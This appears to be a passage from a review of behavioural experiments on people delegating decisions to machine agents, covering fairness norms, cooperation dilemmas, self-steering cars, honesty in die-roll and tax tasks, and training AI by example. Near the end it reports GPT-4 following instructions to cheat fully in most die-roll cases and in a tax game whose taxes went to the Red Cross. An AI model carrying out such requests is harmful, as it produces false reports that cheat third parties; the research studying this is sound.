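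How people treat an agent can depend on its behavior as well as on whether it is labeled a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma, and they knew when the partner was a machine. They cooperated about as often with language models designed to balance self-interest against the common interest as they did with people. They cooperated less with models designed to be selfish and with models that always cooperated. The lower offers and reduced trust in the other experiments may therefore depend partly on what people expect a machine to do, and those expectations can change with experience.

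### What people think an agent should do

People might also treat an agent differently because they apply different norms to it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this by paying people for correctly guessing what most others would consider appropriate. The payment gave them a reason to report the norm they thought others held and not just their own opinion.

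In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each of eleven ways of dividing £10 was in a dictator game. Some rated divisions made by a person, and others rated divisions made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split highest, but people rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when the model made them, including every split that favoured the person it was acting for. The differences were between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

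Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people disapproved more of stingy splits when a model made them. But approval of the equal split fell by about as much when a model chose it (0.20) as approval of a gift of £4 (0.21) or £3 (0.18). People seem to have objected mildly to a machine making the decision, even when it chose what they considered the right answer. These norms don't explain why principals programmed larger offers in the ticket experiments, because raising a gift from £3 to £5 would earn the principal about the same extra approval with a machine as without one.

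In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Overall, they rated refusals by a model about the same as refusals by a person. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to disapprove when a model refused an offer on someone's behalf, because enforcing fairness is usually a person's job. Participants also thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than one from a person.

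People considered it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half the money when a model had made it, which nobody had predicted. Perhaps they thought a machine shouldn't give away so much of its principal's share, even though a refusal in this game leaves the principal with nothing.

The ratings concern a language model making its own decision, whereas the agents in the ticket experiments followed exact instructions. If the same norms apply to both, principals had no reason to think a refusal would look better coming from a machine, so the norms don't explain why people accepted 39 per cent of unfair offers through an agent but 62 per cent in person.

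## Programming an agent in a social dilemma

People may refuse unfair offers out of toughness as well as fairness, so refusals are a poor test of whether instructing a machine makes people more considerate. A better test is a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. A person who cooperates gives something up and somebody else benefits, so cooperation is hard to mistake for toughness.

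### Air conditioning in a stopped car

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) turned the dilemma into a decision about driving. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first of its five experiments, in which 96 Americans each played a computer simulation with three other people. When their car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half decided on the spot, and the other half programmed the car in advance. The game had ten rounds, and the four players decided simultaneously without communicating.

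Some made-up payoffs show why this is a dilemma. Suppose air conditioning is worth 2 points of comfort to the driver who uses it, and each car that leaves it off is worth 1 point of cleaner air to all four drivers. A driver would then earn:

| Other drivers who leave it off | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Turn it on | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A driver always earns 1 point more by turning it on than by leaving it off. But if all four drivers turn it on, they get 2 points each, compared with 4 each if they all leave it off.

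People who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off significantly more often than people who decided on the spot. This experiment had 96 participants, too few for a small effect to be statistically significant, but the difference appeared again in the project's other four experiments, which had about 280 participants each. The whole project had 1,225 participants.

Gratch said in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that representatives make people more selfish. Results that researchers did not want or expect are usually a little more believable, but the surprise adds less credibility here because the same team had already reported in 2016 that people made larger offers through agents.

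### Whether the selfish reward came sooner

De Melo and colleagues think that programming makes selfish short-term rewards stand out less and so encourages cooperation. Present bias could produce the same behaviour if the comfort came immediately and the environmental benefit came later, as they would in a real car.

Suppose a driver values a point for another driver at a fraction *w* of a point of their own. Leaving the air conditioning off is worth 1 + 3*w* to the driver, and turning it on is worth 2, so the driver leaves it off if *w* is above one-third. Now suppose the comfort is immediate, the cleaner air comes later, and present bias reduces later rewards to 80 per cent of their value. While driving, the driver compares 2 with 0.8 × (1 + 3*w*), and leaves the air conditioning off only if *w* is above one-half. When programming in advance, the driver discounts both rewards equally, so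 the threshold returns to one-third. Drivers with a *w* between one-third and one-half would therefore cooperate when programming and defect when driving.

That explanation works only if the two rewards arrive at different times, but in the experiment they arrived together. Participants weren't sitting in a hot car, so they got no immediate comfort from cool air. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a single payoff per round, which depends on everyone's decisions and includes both sides of the trade-off. Present bias reduces the value of either the whole payoff or none of it, so it can't change the choice.

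Salience could still change the threshold, even if the timing of the outcomes stays the same. If a driver gives the comfort only 80 per cent as much attention when programming as on the spot, the comparison is between 1.6 and 1 + 3*w*, and the threshold falls from one-third to one-fifth.

Planning all ten rounds at once may also lead people to cooperate out of self-interest. In the made-up game, a driver who turns on the air conditioning earns 1 extra point now, but loses 9 points later if this annoys one other driver into doing the same for the nine remaining rounds. Someone who plans the whole trip may notice this more easily than someone who decides stop by stop. Later rounds were only minutes away, so the difference would be a matter of foresight more than impatience.

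According to Pacific Standard, the effect of programming did not depend on whether the other players behaved cooperatively or competitively. This counts against the idea that people cooperated only to keep others cooperating. If that were the reason, programming should have helped less once it was clear that the others were competitive.

### What people said they were thinking about

The second experiment tested the salience explanation with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one thing affects another through a third, in this case how much participants said short-term rewards had mattered to them. The analysis first estimates how much programming changes those reports, then how closely the reports are associated with cooperation among people in the same condition. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that passes through salience. For instance,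 if programming lowered reported salience by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation less was associated with 0.4 more cooperation, the indirect effect would be 0.2.

Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the experiment supported the salience explanation: programming made selfish short-term rewards less relevant, which led to more cooperation. Salience would have been a poor candidate if people who programmed had been as interested in short-term rewards as people who drove.

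But the first step is better supported than the second. Researchers randomly assign people to program or drive, so a difference between the groups' reports is probably an effect of programming. How salient each person finds the reward isn't randomly assigned. Someone who left the air conditioning off may afterwards say that comfort didn't matter much because that makes sense of the choice. In that case cooperation caused the report, and the analysis would give the same 0.2. Programming might also make people think about what a decent driver would do, which could increase cooperation and make comfort seem less important.

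To settle this, an experimenter would have to change salience directly. For example, half of the people in each group could see the points for comfort in large type, and the rest could see them in small type. If salience explains the effect, large type should make programmers behave more like drivers, and small type should make drivers behave more like programmers. If people merely report low salience after cooperating, type size should make little difference.

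The salience explanation also predicts whose behaviour programming should change. In the made-up game, a driver with a *w* of zero always turns the air conditioning on and a driver with a *w* of one always leaves it off, so only drivers in between respond to programming. In the first experiment, people's social values made no reliable difference to the effect of programming. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because 96 people are too few for a good test. If half of them were selfish, each combination of values and condition would have had only about 24 people.

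### Changing the program

In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their vehicles during the game, and they still cooperated more than people who drove. The effect of programming therefore doesn't require a binding commitment, although being unable to go back on an instruction may also help people cooperate.

Inertia might be part of the reason. People who can change a program at every stop still have to decide to do so, and many people leave settings alone. In an experiment in China, as in the American experiments, people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance than when they chose directly. Consistent with inertia, when an automatic system made the decision and people could change it, those whose system started out more cooperative also ended up cooperating more. This looks like a default effect, which could increase or reduce cooperation depending on who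 chooses the default.

The Chinese participants' choices were also more evenly balanced between cooperation and defection, while a large share of participants in Western studies always cooperated or always defected. The researchers attributed this difference to culture. Since these were separate experiments, differences in the samples or procedures could explain it equally well.

In the fourth American experiment, people also adjusted their programs to how the other players had treated them. This is compatible with the finding that programming helped whether the others were kind or not, because bad treatment can reduce cooperation equally among people who program and people who drive, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

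The fifth experiment replaced the cars with an abstract social dilemma, and the effect remained, so it doesn't depend on what people think about driving or the environment. The result also makes the word "temptation" harder to apply, because an abstract game offers no comfort to look forward to, only a larger payoff for defecting. Whatever programming makes less salient must therefore be something as abstract as that payoff.

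The machine itself may not matter much either. In the ticket experiments by the same team, people who filled in a form refused unfair offers about as often as people who programmed an agent. Planning may explain the results of the vehicle experiments too.

### Sharing the cost of avoiding a loss

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* concerns people who gain by defecting against each other. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game in which a group has to act together to avoid a probable loss, as countries do with climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there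 is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything.

An equal share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each person keeps 20 units, whereas if nobody pays, each keeps only 4 on average (a tenth of 40). But each person would most like the other five to cover the cost.

Past research gave Fernández Domingos and colleagues reasons to expect either result from agents. They describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing money could choose a human agent to do it for them. People tended to choose the agents who gave least, which let them avoid responsibility for being stingy. In an experiment by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, however, delegating to people helped groups coordinate on a shared target.

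In one version of the new experiment, participants picked one of five ready-made agents. Three contributed a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "compensator" contributed only when the other five players had put in 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent contributed only when they had put in 10 or more. Participants saw letters instead of these names. In another version, they customised an agent by choosing its first contribution, a threshold, and how much it would contribute when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold. In a third, three people played alongside three agents that earlier participants had programmed.

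| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six customised agents | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The apparently large improvement with agents comes from a small number of groups. Even with both kinds of agent combined, the success rate (20 of 23 groups) was not significantly different from that of the human groups (8 of 12; p is about .20 by Fisher's exact test). If two more human groups had succeeded, their rate would have been 83 per cent, almost the same as with agents. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play directly or use an agent.

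Agents also made the payoffs more unequal. A group can succeed and still have unequal payoffs. Suppose four agents always contribute 2, one always contributes 4 and one contributes nothing. They put in 12 units per round and reach exactly 120. The owner of the agent that contributes 4 ends with nothing, the owner of the agent that contributes nothing keeps all 40 units, and the other four owners keep 20 each. Six people playing directly would probably notice this by the third round, and the person contributing 4 could stop giving so much.

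Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents helped because they follow their instructions to the end, whereas people who see somebody contributing nothing may feel betrayed and stop contributing themselves. The vehicle experiments show that this kind of commitment isn't always needed, but it may matter more in a game where one angry player can make the whole group fail.

It is less clear that people became more generous. Of the 48 participants who customised an agent, 31 per cent made it contribute 2 in every round, and 41 per cent made it compensate for the others. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call compensating mostly selfish when people do it in person, because it means contributing no more than necessary and letting others contribute if they will. An agent that makes up a shortfall can save the group even if its owner cares no more about the group than before.

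Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although more of those who had customised an agent were willing to use one again. People in the mixed groups also underrated the agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, when the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Aiming well and missing

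Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested the idea again with 460 people in 115 groups. This larger experiment did not reproduce the higher success rate with agents. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target (84 per cent), compared with 42 of the 71 groups that used agents (59 per cent).

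This version had groups of four, a target of 80 and a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. Some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. With five options, 91 per cent of the groups that played directly succeeded, but only about half of those with agents did. With three options, there was no reliable difference in success, and the groups with agents contributed more.

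Groups can contribute enough on average and still often fail, because each group succeeds only if it reaches the target. Two groups that put in 70 and 90 units average the same as two groups that each put in 80, but only the group that put in 90 succeeds. People who played directly could watch the account and adjust, so their groups' totals stayed close to 80. Agents could respond to what the others had done and switch once to a second strategy, but their owners had to plan for all of this beforehand. The agent groups' totals were much more spread out.

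Success rates are therefore a poor measure of how cooperative people are when they instruct an agent, because a group of well-meaning owners can miss the target and a group can also reach it through agents that contribute more than they need to. With three options, groups with agents contributed an average of nearly 92 units in the first game, 12 more than necessary. Individuals with agents contributed in more rounds than individuals who played directly, with either number of options. That is better evidence of willingness to cooperate, but it doesn't account for the size of contributions. Somebody who contributes 1 unit in every round has contributed in more rounds than somebody who contributes 4 units in half of them.

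After the first game, participants learned that they would play again with the same group and could reprogram their agents. With three options, the groups with agents corrected their average to almost exactly 80. People whose agents had failed raised their contributions, while groups that had failed when playing directly contributed much less the second time. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who program an agent stay "cold", either because they are not reacting to others during play or because they see a low contribution as a mistake.

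That is plausible, but only seven of the groups that played directly had failed in the first game, so there is little evidence that failure discouraged them. People with agents also saw how the others had programmed theirs. Most agents adjusted their contributions to what others gave, so people could see that a low contributor hadn't necessarily meant to cheat them. People who played directly didn't have this information. Giving up wasn't obviously foolish either, because with a 50 per cent risk, a person who contributes nothing and lets the group fail expects to keep 20 of their 40 units on average, the same amount an equal contributor keeps after success.

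Ready-made agents might avoid some of the programming errors. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of the collective-risk dilemma in which people could play or delegate. Choosing a predefined agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. Terrucha and colleagues tested only agents that people had configured themselves, so their results don't contradict this.

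### Four games with different answers

Terrucha has since worked with Nils Köbis on a broader comparison, *Delegation to artificial intelligence in social dilemmas*, which she presented at a conference in Japan in June 2026. According to her research centre, RC Trust (2026), the preregistered project is designed for 3,200 participants, who decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. Those who delegate may write rules for an agent, set its goal, select the data it learns from, or write a prompt for a language model.

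The project uses the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, each player would prefer the other to do the work, but both do worst if neither does it. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst.

In the first results, delegation made people more generous in the dictator game and less cooperative in the other three. RC Trust reports the direction of these effects but not their size. It also doesn't separate the results for the four ways of delegating, though writing exact rules might have a different effect from writing a prompt.

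Even so, the results are a problem for salience as a general explanation. If instructing a machine weakens the pull of selfish rewards, cooperation should rise in the prisoner's dilemma, as it did in the vehicle experiments. The stag hunt is even stronger evidence because it contains no selfish temptation. A player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. The obstacle to cooperation is the fear that the other player won't cooperate.

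Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4, cooperating alone pays 0 and not cooperating always pays 3. Cooperating is then worth the risk only if the other player is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate. Two equally kind people can therefore choose differently if one thinks this chance is 80 per cent and the other thinks it is 70 per cent.

This suggests a possible reason for the split between the games. In the dictator game nobody has to predict what anyone else will do, so the result depends only on how generous a person wants to be. In the other three, delegation could reduce cooperation by making people less confident about their partner, especially if they think the partner may also be using an agent. The participants of Fernández Domingos and colleagues underrated agents in this way, and people who faced ChatGPT in the experiments of Dvorak and colleagues trusted it less than they trusted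 a person. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why people in the vehicle experiments cooperated more through their cars, although they too had to predict what others would do.

Terrucha and Köbis also found that people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves. If people generally decide this way, those who choose to use an agent may behave differently from those who use one because an experimenter told them to.

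### Cars that steer themselves out of trouble

Driving assistance, by contrast, can change how drivers treat each other without anyone writing an instruction. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 300 people in 150 pairs drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the other end quickly, and leaving the road cut their speed by 75 per cent. Over ten rounds with the same partner, they could take turns giving way.

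This is the chicken game, also called the snowdrift game. Some cars gave only a warning. Others stopped automatically once when they came near an obstacle (autobraking), swerved automatically at the last moment (autosteering), or did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

Among pairs who could send messages, drivers took turns in 24.7 per cent of rounds without assistance, 32.0 per cent with autobraking and none with autosteering. Among pairs who couldn't communicate, autobraking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6 per cent without assistance to 48.6 per cent, while autosteering reduced it to 4.7 per cent.

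Most of the change with autosteering has a simple explanation in the payoffs. Suppose an empty road is worth $1.00 and swerving costs 40 cents of it. If automatic swerving costs only 30 cents, a driver earns:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, no assistance | $0 | $1.00 |
| Go straight, autosteering | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| Swerve | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Without assistance, a driver earns more by swerving if the other driver goes straight, but with autosteering, going straight earns more whatever the other driver does. If both go straight, they get 70 cents each, less than the 80 cents they could average by taking turns. Autosteering has turned the chicken game into a prisoner's dilemma, so a driver could stop giving way without having become more selfish.

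Judging by the actual earnings, drivers had even less reason to take turns. Pairs with autosteering earned more than pairs in any other condition, including those who successfully took turns. With messaging, they averaged 65 cents per round, compared with 56 cents for pairs without assistance. In terms of the example, automatic swerving must have cost less than half as much as swerving by hand. If it cost 15 cents, both drivers would get 85 cents by going straight, and they would earn less by taking turns.

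Shirado and colleagues interpret the difference in earnings as a 14.7 per cent surcharge that people without assistance paid for the chance to cooperate. But nobody chose which car to drive, so the difference doesn't measure how much they valued that chance. Shirado and colleagues also infer people's concern for others from how far each car drove on and off the road, and conclude that autosteering made most drivers self-centred. But going straight imposes much less on somebody whose car will swerve cheaply and safely, so it is weaker evidence of the driver's motives.

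The cars with both systems provide better evidence that something besides the payoffs changed. In these cars, automatic swerving cost more than swerving by hand, so taking turns was again the most profitable arrangement. Yet pairs who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, and they used the messages far less than people without assistance did. Perhaps drivers who know they can't crash head-on no longer feel they have a problem to solve together.

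These results don't contradict the vehicle experiments of de Melo and colleagues, because the two teams changed different things. De Melo and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but had people decide earlier. Shirado and colleagues had people decide on the spot but changed what happened when neither driver gave way. Their drivers also didn't choose how the car would swerve, so relying on its emergency steering didn't involve deciding in advance how to treat other people, as instructing a car to let others pass does.

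In a later experiment, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) found that real-world settings encouraged people to communicate and take turns. When a realistic setting was combined with autosteering, the effect of autosteering was stronger. The air-conditioning dilemma took place entirely in a simulation, so realism might change that result too, for instance if drivers felt actual heat.

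The effect of autosteering may also outlast the system. In an additional part of the 2023 experiment, 15 pairs began with autosteering and lost it after five rounds. Afterwards, they gave way no more often than expected with the system still on. However, these pairs had never developed a habit of taking turns, and they had only five rounds to start one.

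## How the form of an instruction changes honesty

What people tell a machine to do in a social dilemma depends partly on what they expect from the other players. Honesty is easier to study in this respect, because people can lie without another player. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how honestly people report their own results with how honestly they tell a machine agent to report them. The project consisted of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

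### Ten rolls of a die

Most of the evidence comes from the die-roll task, a common test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number from one to six and earns that many cents. Köbis and colleagues used ten rolls. Everyone saw the same sequence, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Two of the rolls were sixes, which left eight chances to gain by lying.

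In the original version of the task, only the participant sees the die. Köbis and colleagues showed the roll on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest but lets researchers check every report. The sums are tiny, but other research has found that behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

In the first study, 597 Americans took part. One randomly chosen group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a machine agent, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

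- **Rules.** Participants stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. To cheat, they had to tell it to report, say, a six when the die showed a one.
- **Training data.** Participants chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another some reports were too high, and in the third every report was a six. Each set listed ten rolls but only five reports, to create some of the uncertainty that comes with delegating.
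- **A goal.** Participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, offered the same machines but let participants report for themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was on offer. In this table, the last column covers only the people who chose to delegate, except in the first row:

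| Who reported, and how | Honest | 95% interval, delegation required | 95% interval, delegation voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90 to 98% | 93 to 99% |
| A machine following rules | about 75% | 67 to 81% | 67 to 84% |
| A machine learning from chosen data | about 50% | 43 to 60% | 37 to 58% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | 12 to 16% | 8 to 19% | 10 to 25% |

Requiring people to delegate made little difference to what they told the machine. The second study alone would be weaker evidence, because dishonest people might have been keener to delegate, but that can't explain the result with the dial. Of the 200 people who could use the dial, 99 did, and about 16 of those were honest. Even if everyone who turned it down told the truth, fewer than 60 per cent of the 200 would have been honest, compared with about 95 per cent of the people who had no machine.

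People gave all three kinds of instruction in advance, to a machine, for the same small reward. If honesty depended only on when people decide, or only on having a machine carry out the decision, the three honesty rates should have been about the same. Construal level theory also fits the results poorly if distance is supposed to strengthen moral principles. A dial labelled with purposes seems to invite more abstract thinking than a list of six numbers, so it should have produced the most honest instructions, but it produced the least honest. A defender could reply that profit is as abstract a purpose as accuracy, but then the theory makes no prediction here.

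People who wrote rules giving a number for every possible roll became less honest, whereas people in the lottery-ticket experiments of de Melo and colleagues who marked an answer for every possible offer became stricter about fairness. Averages across several kinds of instruction, such as the first results of Terrucha and Köbis, may therefore hide large differences.

### What a vague instruction lets people avoid

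Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others. Someone who writes a rule to report a one as a six has to face that the rule is plainly a lie. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" gets the same result, but has only asked for money and left the machine to work out how to get it. If anyone objects, they can say that they never asked for false reports.

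Businesses can unintentionally end up in a similar position. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives the example of a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Probably nobody had told the algorithm to do that, only to pursue profit.

People cheated more as the instructions became less explicit, which fits this explanation. Confusion about the machines is a less likely cause. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, and the most common prediction was right each time. Most people who chose the dishonest examples therefore probably had a good idea of what the machine would do.

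However, the way the researchers counted honest people probably exaggerates the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven positions counts as honest, so if people set it at random, 14 per cent would count as honest, which is about what happened. With the training data, random choices would have made a third of people honest. Also, someone using the dial who avoids extreme answers might stop one notch short of full accuracy. That counts as partial cheating, although it would earn only about 4 extra cents if the notches are evenly spaced.

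People clearly weren't setting the dial at random, though. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with it chose maximum profit. That is at least 28 per cent of everyone who used it, twice what chance would produce. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial. The dial almost certainly increased cheating a great deal, but the 12 to 16 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many people remain honest when they set a goal.

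The group that wrote rules could not use vague instructions to deny responsibility, so Köbis and colleagues expected lying this way to feel about as wrong as lying in person. Instead, honesty was about 20 percentage points lower in both studies. Something other than deniability must explain this fall from 95 per cent to 75, though deniability might explain the further fall to about 15.

A lie may be less vivid when it is written into a rule. Someone reporting in person sees a one and types a six into the computer that just displayed the one, while someone writing a rule isn't lying about any particular roll. Rule writers may feel less uneasy for the same reason that people may feel less angry about an unfair offer they haven't yet received. Alternatively, participants may have treated the rules as a small programming puzzle, which they solved by earning as much as possible.

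Differences in the opportunity to lie don't explain the drop, since a false number paid in a similar share of cases, five of the six boxes on the rule form and eight of the ten rolls. The presence of a computer doesn't explain it either. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person, but here both groups entered their answers on a computer. To separate the effect of deciding in advance from the effect of handing the task over, the studies would have needed a third group that filled in the rules with no machine agent involved. De Melo and colleagues included such a group in their work with lottery tickets.

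Either vagueness or a sense of permission could explain the cheating with data and goals. An experimenter who supplies a dial marked "maximize profit", or a set of examples in which every report is a six, seems to be treating these as acceptable choices. People who report their own rolls get no such hint. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing people the exact ten reports that each setting would produce before they confirm it. If vagueness makes cheating easy, this preview should bring honesty close to the rate with rules, but if people think they have permission, it should change little. Köbis and colleagues asked participants afterwards about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions but found no clear way to interpret the answers, so their explanation rests on the pattern of honesty rates.

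### Asking in words

People now often instruct machines in ordinary language, for example by typing a request to ChatGPT. A person can follow the same request, so human and machine agents can be compared directly. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and for a human agent, and also reported die rolls themselves. They then stated which numbers they expected the agents to report, which showed how much cheating they intended.

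By this measure, about 25 per cent of the instructions were requests for some cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. Other people who read the instructions put the share at 40 per cent, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have hinted at cheating and then described their request as honest. The readers may also have seen hints in wording that was merely clumsy.

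This result fits poorly with the vagueness explanation. Köbis and colleagues count ordinary language among the instructions that let people stay vague, and a participant could easily have written "do whatever is best for me". Yet even by the readers' count, people asked for less cheating in words than they did with training data or the dial. Perhaps putting a request into words makes people more aware of what they are asking for. Some participants still knowingly asked for cheating. The Max Planck Institute quotes one instruction that includes the words "please cheat for the maximum".

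The procedure may also have made it harder for participants to write vague instructions. Before writing, they watched a short video of a machine following honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, so they knew what each kind of wording would produce. Because participants also reported rolls in person, some may have wanted their instructions to match their own conduct.

These instructions are the best evidence on whether it matters that the agent is a machine, because requests to humans and machines took the same form. In the die-roll task, people did not reliably ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to (p = .12). A second study used a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it. A 35 per cent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, which most participants strongly supported, so cheating had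 an obvious victim. People intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent (p = .001).

That difference could add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system, but it is much smaller than the differences between rules, data and goals. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute's account that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions", and that people may ask machines for things they would not ask of other humans. The studies support the first claim better than the second. "Distance" here means how far people feel removed from responsibility for an act, which differs from its meaning in construal level theory. A human agent can create this distance too.

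People did treat humans and machines differently when they selected an agent instead of instructing one. In a supplementary study, they saw several agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

When instructed to cheat fully, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 26 per cent in the tax game, compared with 93 and 61 per cent for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Equally dishonest requests can therefore lead to more dishonest reports when a machine receives them. Newer models may refuse more or less often, but this would not change what the participants had asked for.

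After trying both kinds of agent, 74 per cent of people said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Teaching by example

In the die-roll studies, people who used training data picked examples that somebody else had produced. A machine can also learn from its principal's own choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*.

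Their first experiment had 213 participants, who each accepted or refused 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the control group nothing about training. The group told about training refused more of the unfair offers of $1 to $3 (p = .01). Judging by the reported test statistic, the difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two groups treated larger offers alike.

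The hope of better offers later can't be the main reason the trainers refused unfair ones. They would benefit if the AI learned to make better offers, since they would meet it in a later session with bonuses three times as large. To test this motive, the second experiment, with more than 330 people, added a group whose AI would meet only other participants. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves (p = .69), and both groups refused more than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. TRIADS, the data science institute at Washington University that funded the work, describes much the same results in a further version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the AI.

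Refusing every unfair offer in these experiments cost a person only about 5 cents on average, because the bonus was 5 per cent of a single round that the researchers picked at random. It is also unclear whether people were trying to teach the AI. In every round, the trainers saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning from them, while the control group saw neither. Feeling watched could have made the trainers stick more closely to a norm of fairness. That would also explain why it didn't matter who would meet the AI, since all the trainers in the second experiment saw the webcam. A control group with the webcam but no mention of training would help settle this.

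Kool offers a similar caution about motives in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. He says that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

An earlier experiment suggests that people care less about an AI's effect on strangers when fairness costs more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), people played the dictator game 30 times, choosing each time between two ways of dividing money with a partner. A machine-learning program then used these choices to predict each person's choice in a 31st round, and the prediction determined what both partners were paid. Some participants also learned that the program would decide for a future pair. They were no less selfish than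 the others, even when they would receive a share of what the future person in their own role earned.

People became less selfish when there was a 50 per cent chance that the program's decision would apply with the roles reversed. The selfish options still earned them more on average, so greed alone can't explain the change, but caution might. Suppose the program can give the decision-maker $10 and the partner $2, or $6 and $5 respectively. With an even chance of a swap, the first division is worth $6 on average to the decision-maker and the second $5.50, but the first could leave them with only $2. A cautious person might therefore train the program to choose the second. When a swap was possible, people were even less selfish if the program would also decide for a future pair.

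The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone, including the comparison group, that a program would learn from their choices. They tested only whether it mattered who would be affected, and Treiman and colleagues also found that this made little difference. The extra refusals appeared when Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had not been told about it.

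Training an AI can also change how people behave afterwards. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same basic result. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. The former trainers continued to behave differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. One session is a short time to form a habit, and some people may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. Either way, the result resembles Elmalech and colleagues' finding that students who had written a program for a game then played it differently themselves.

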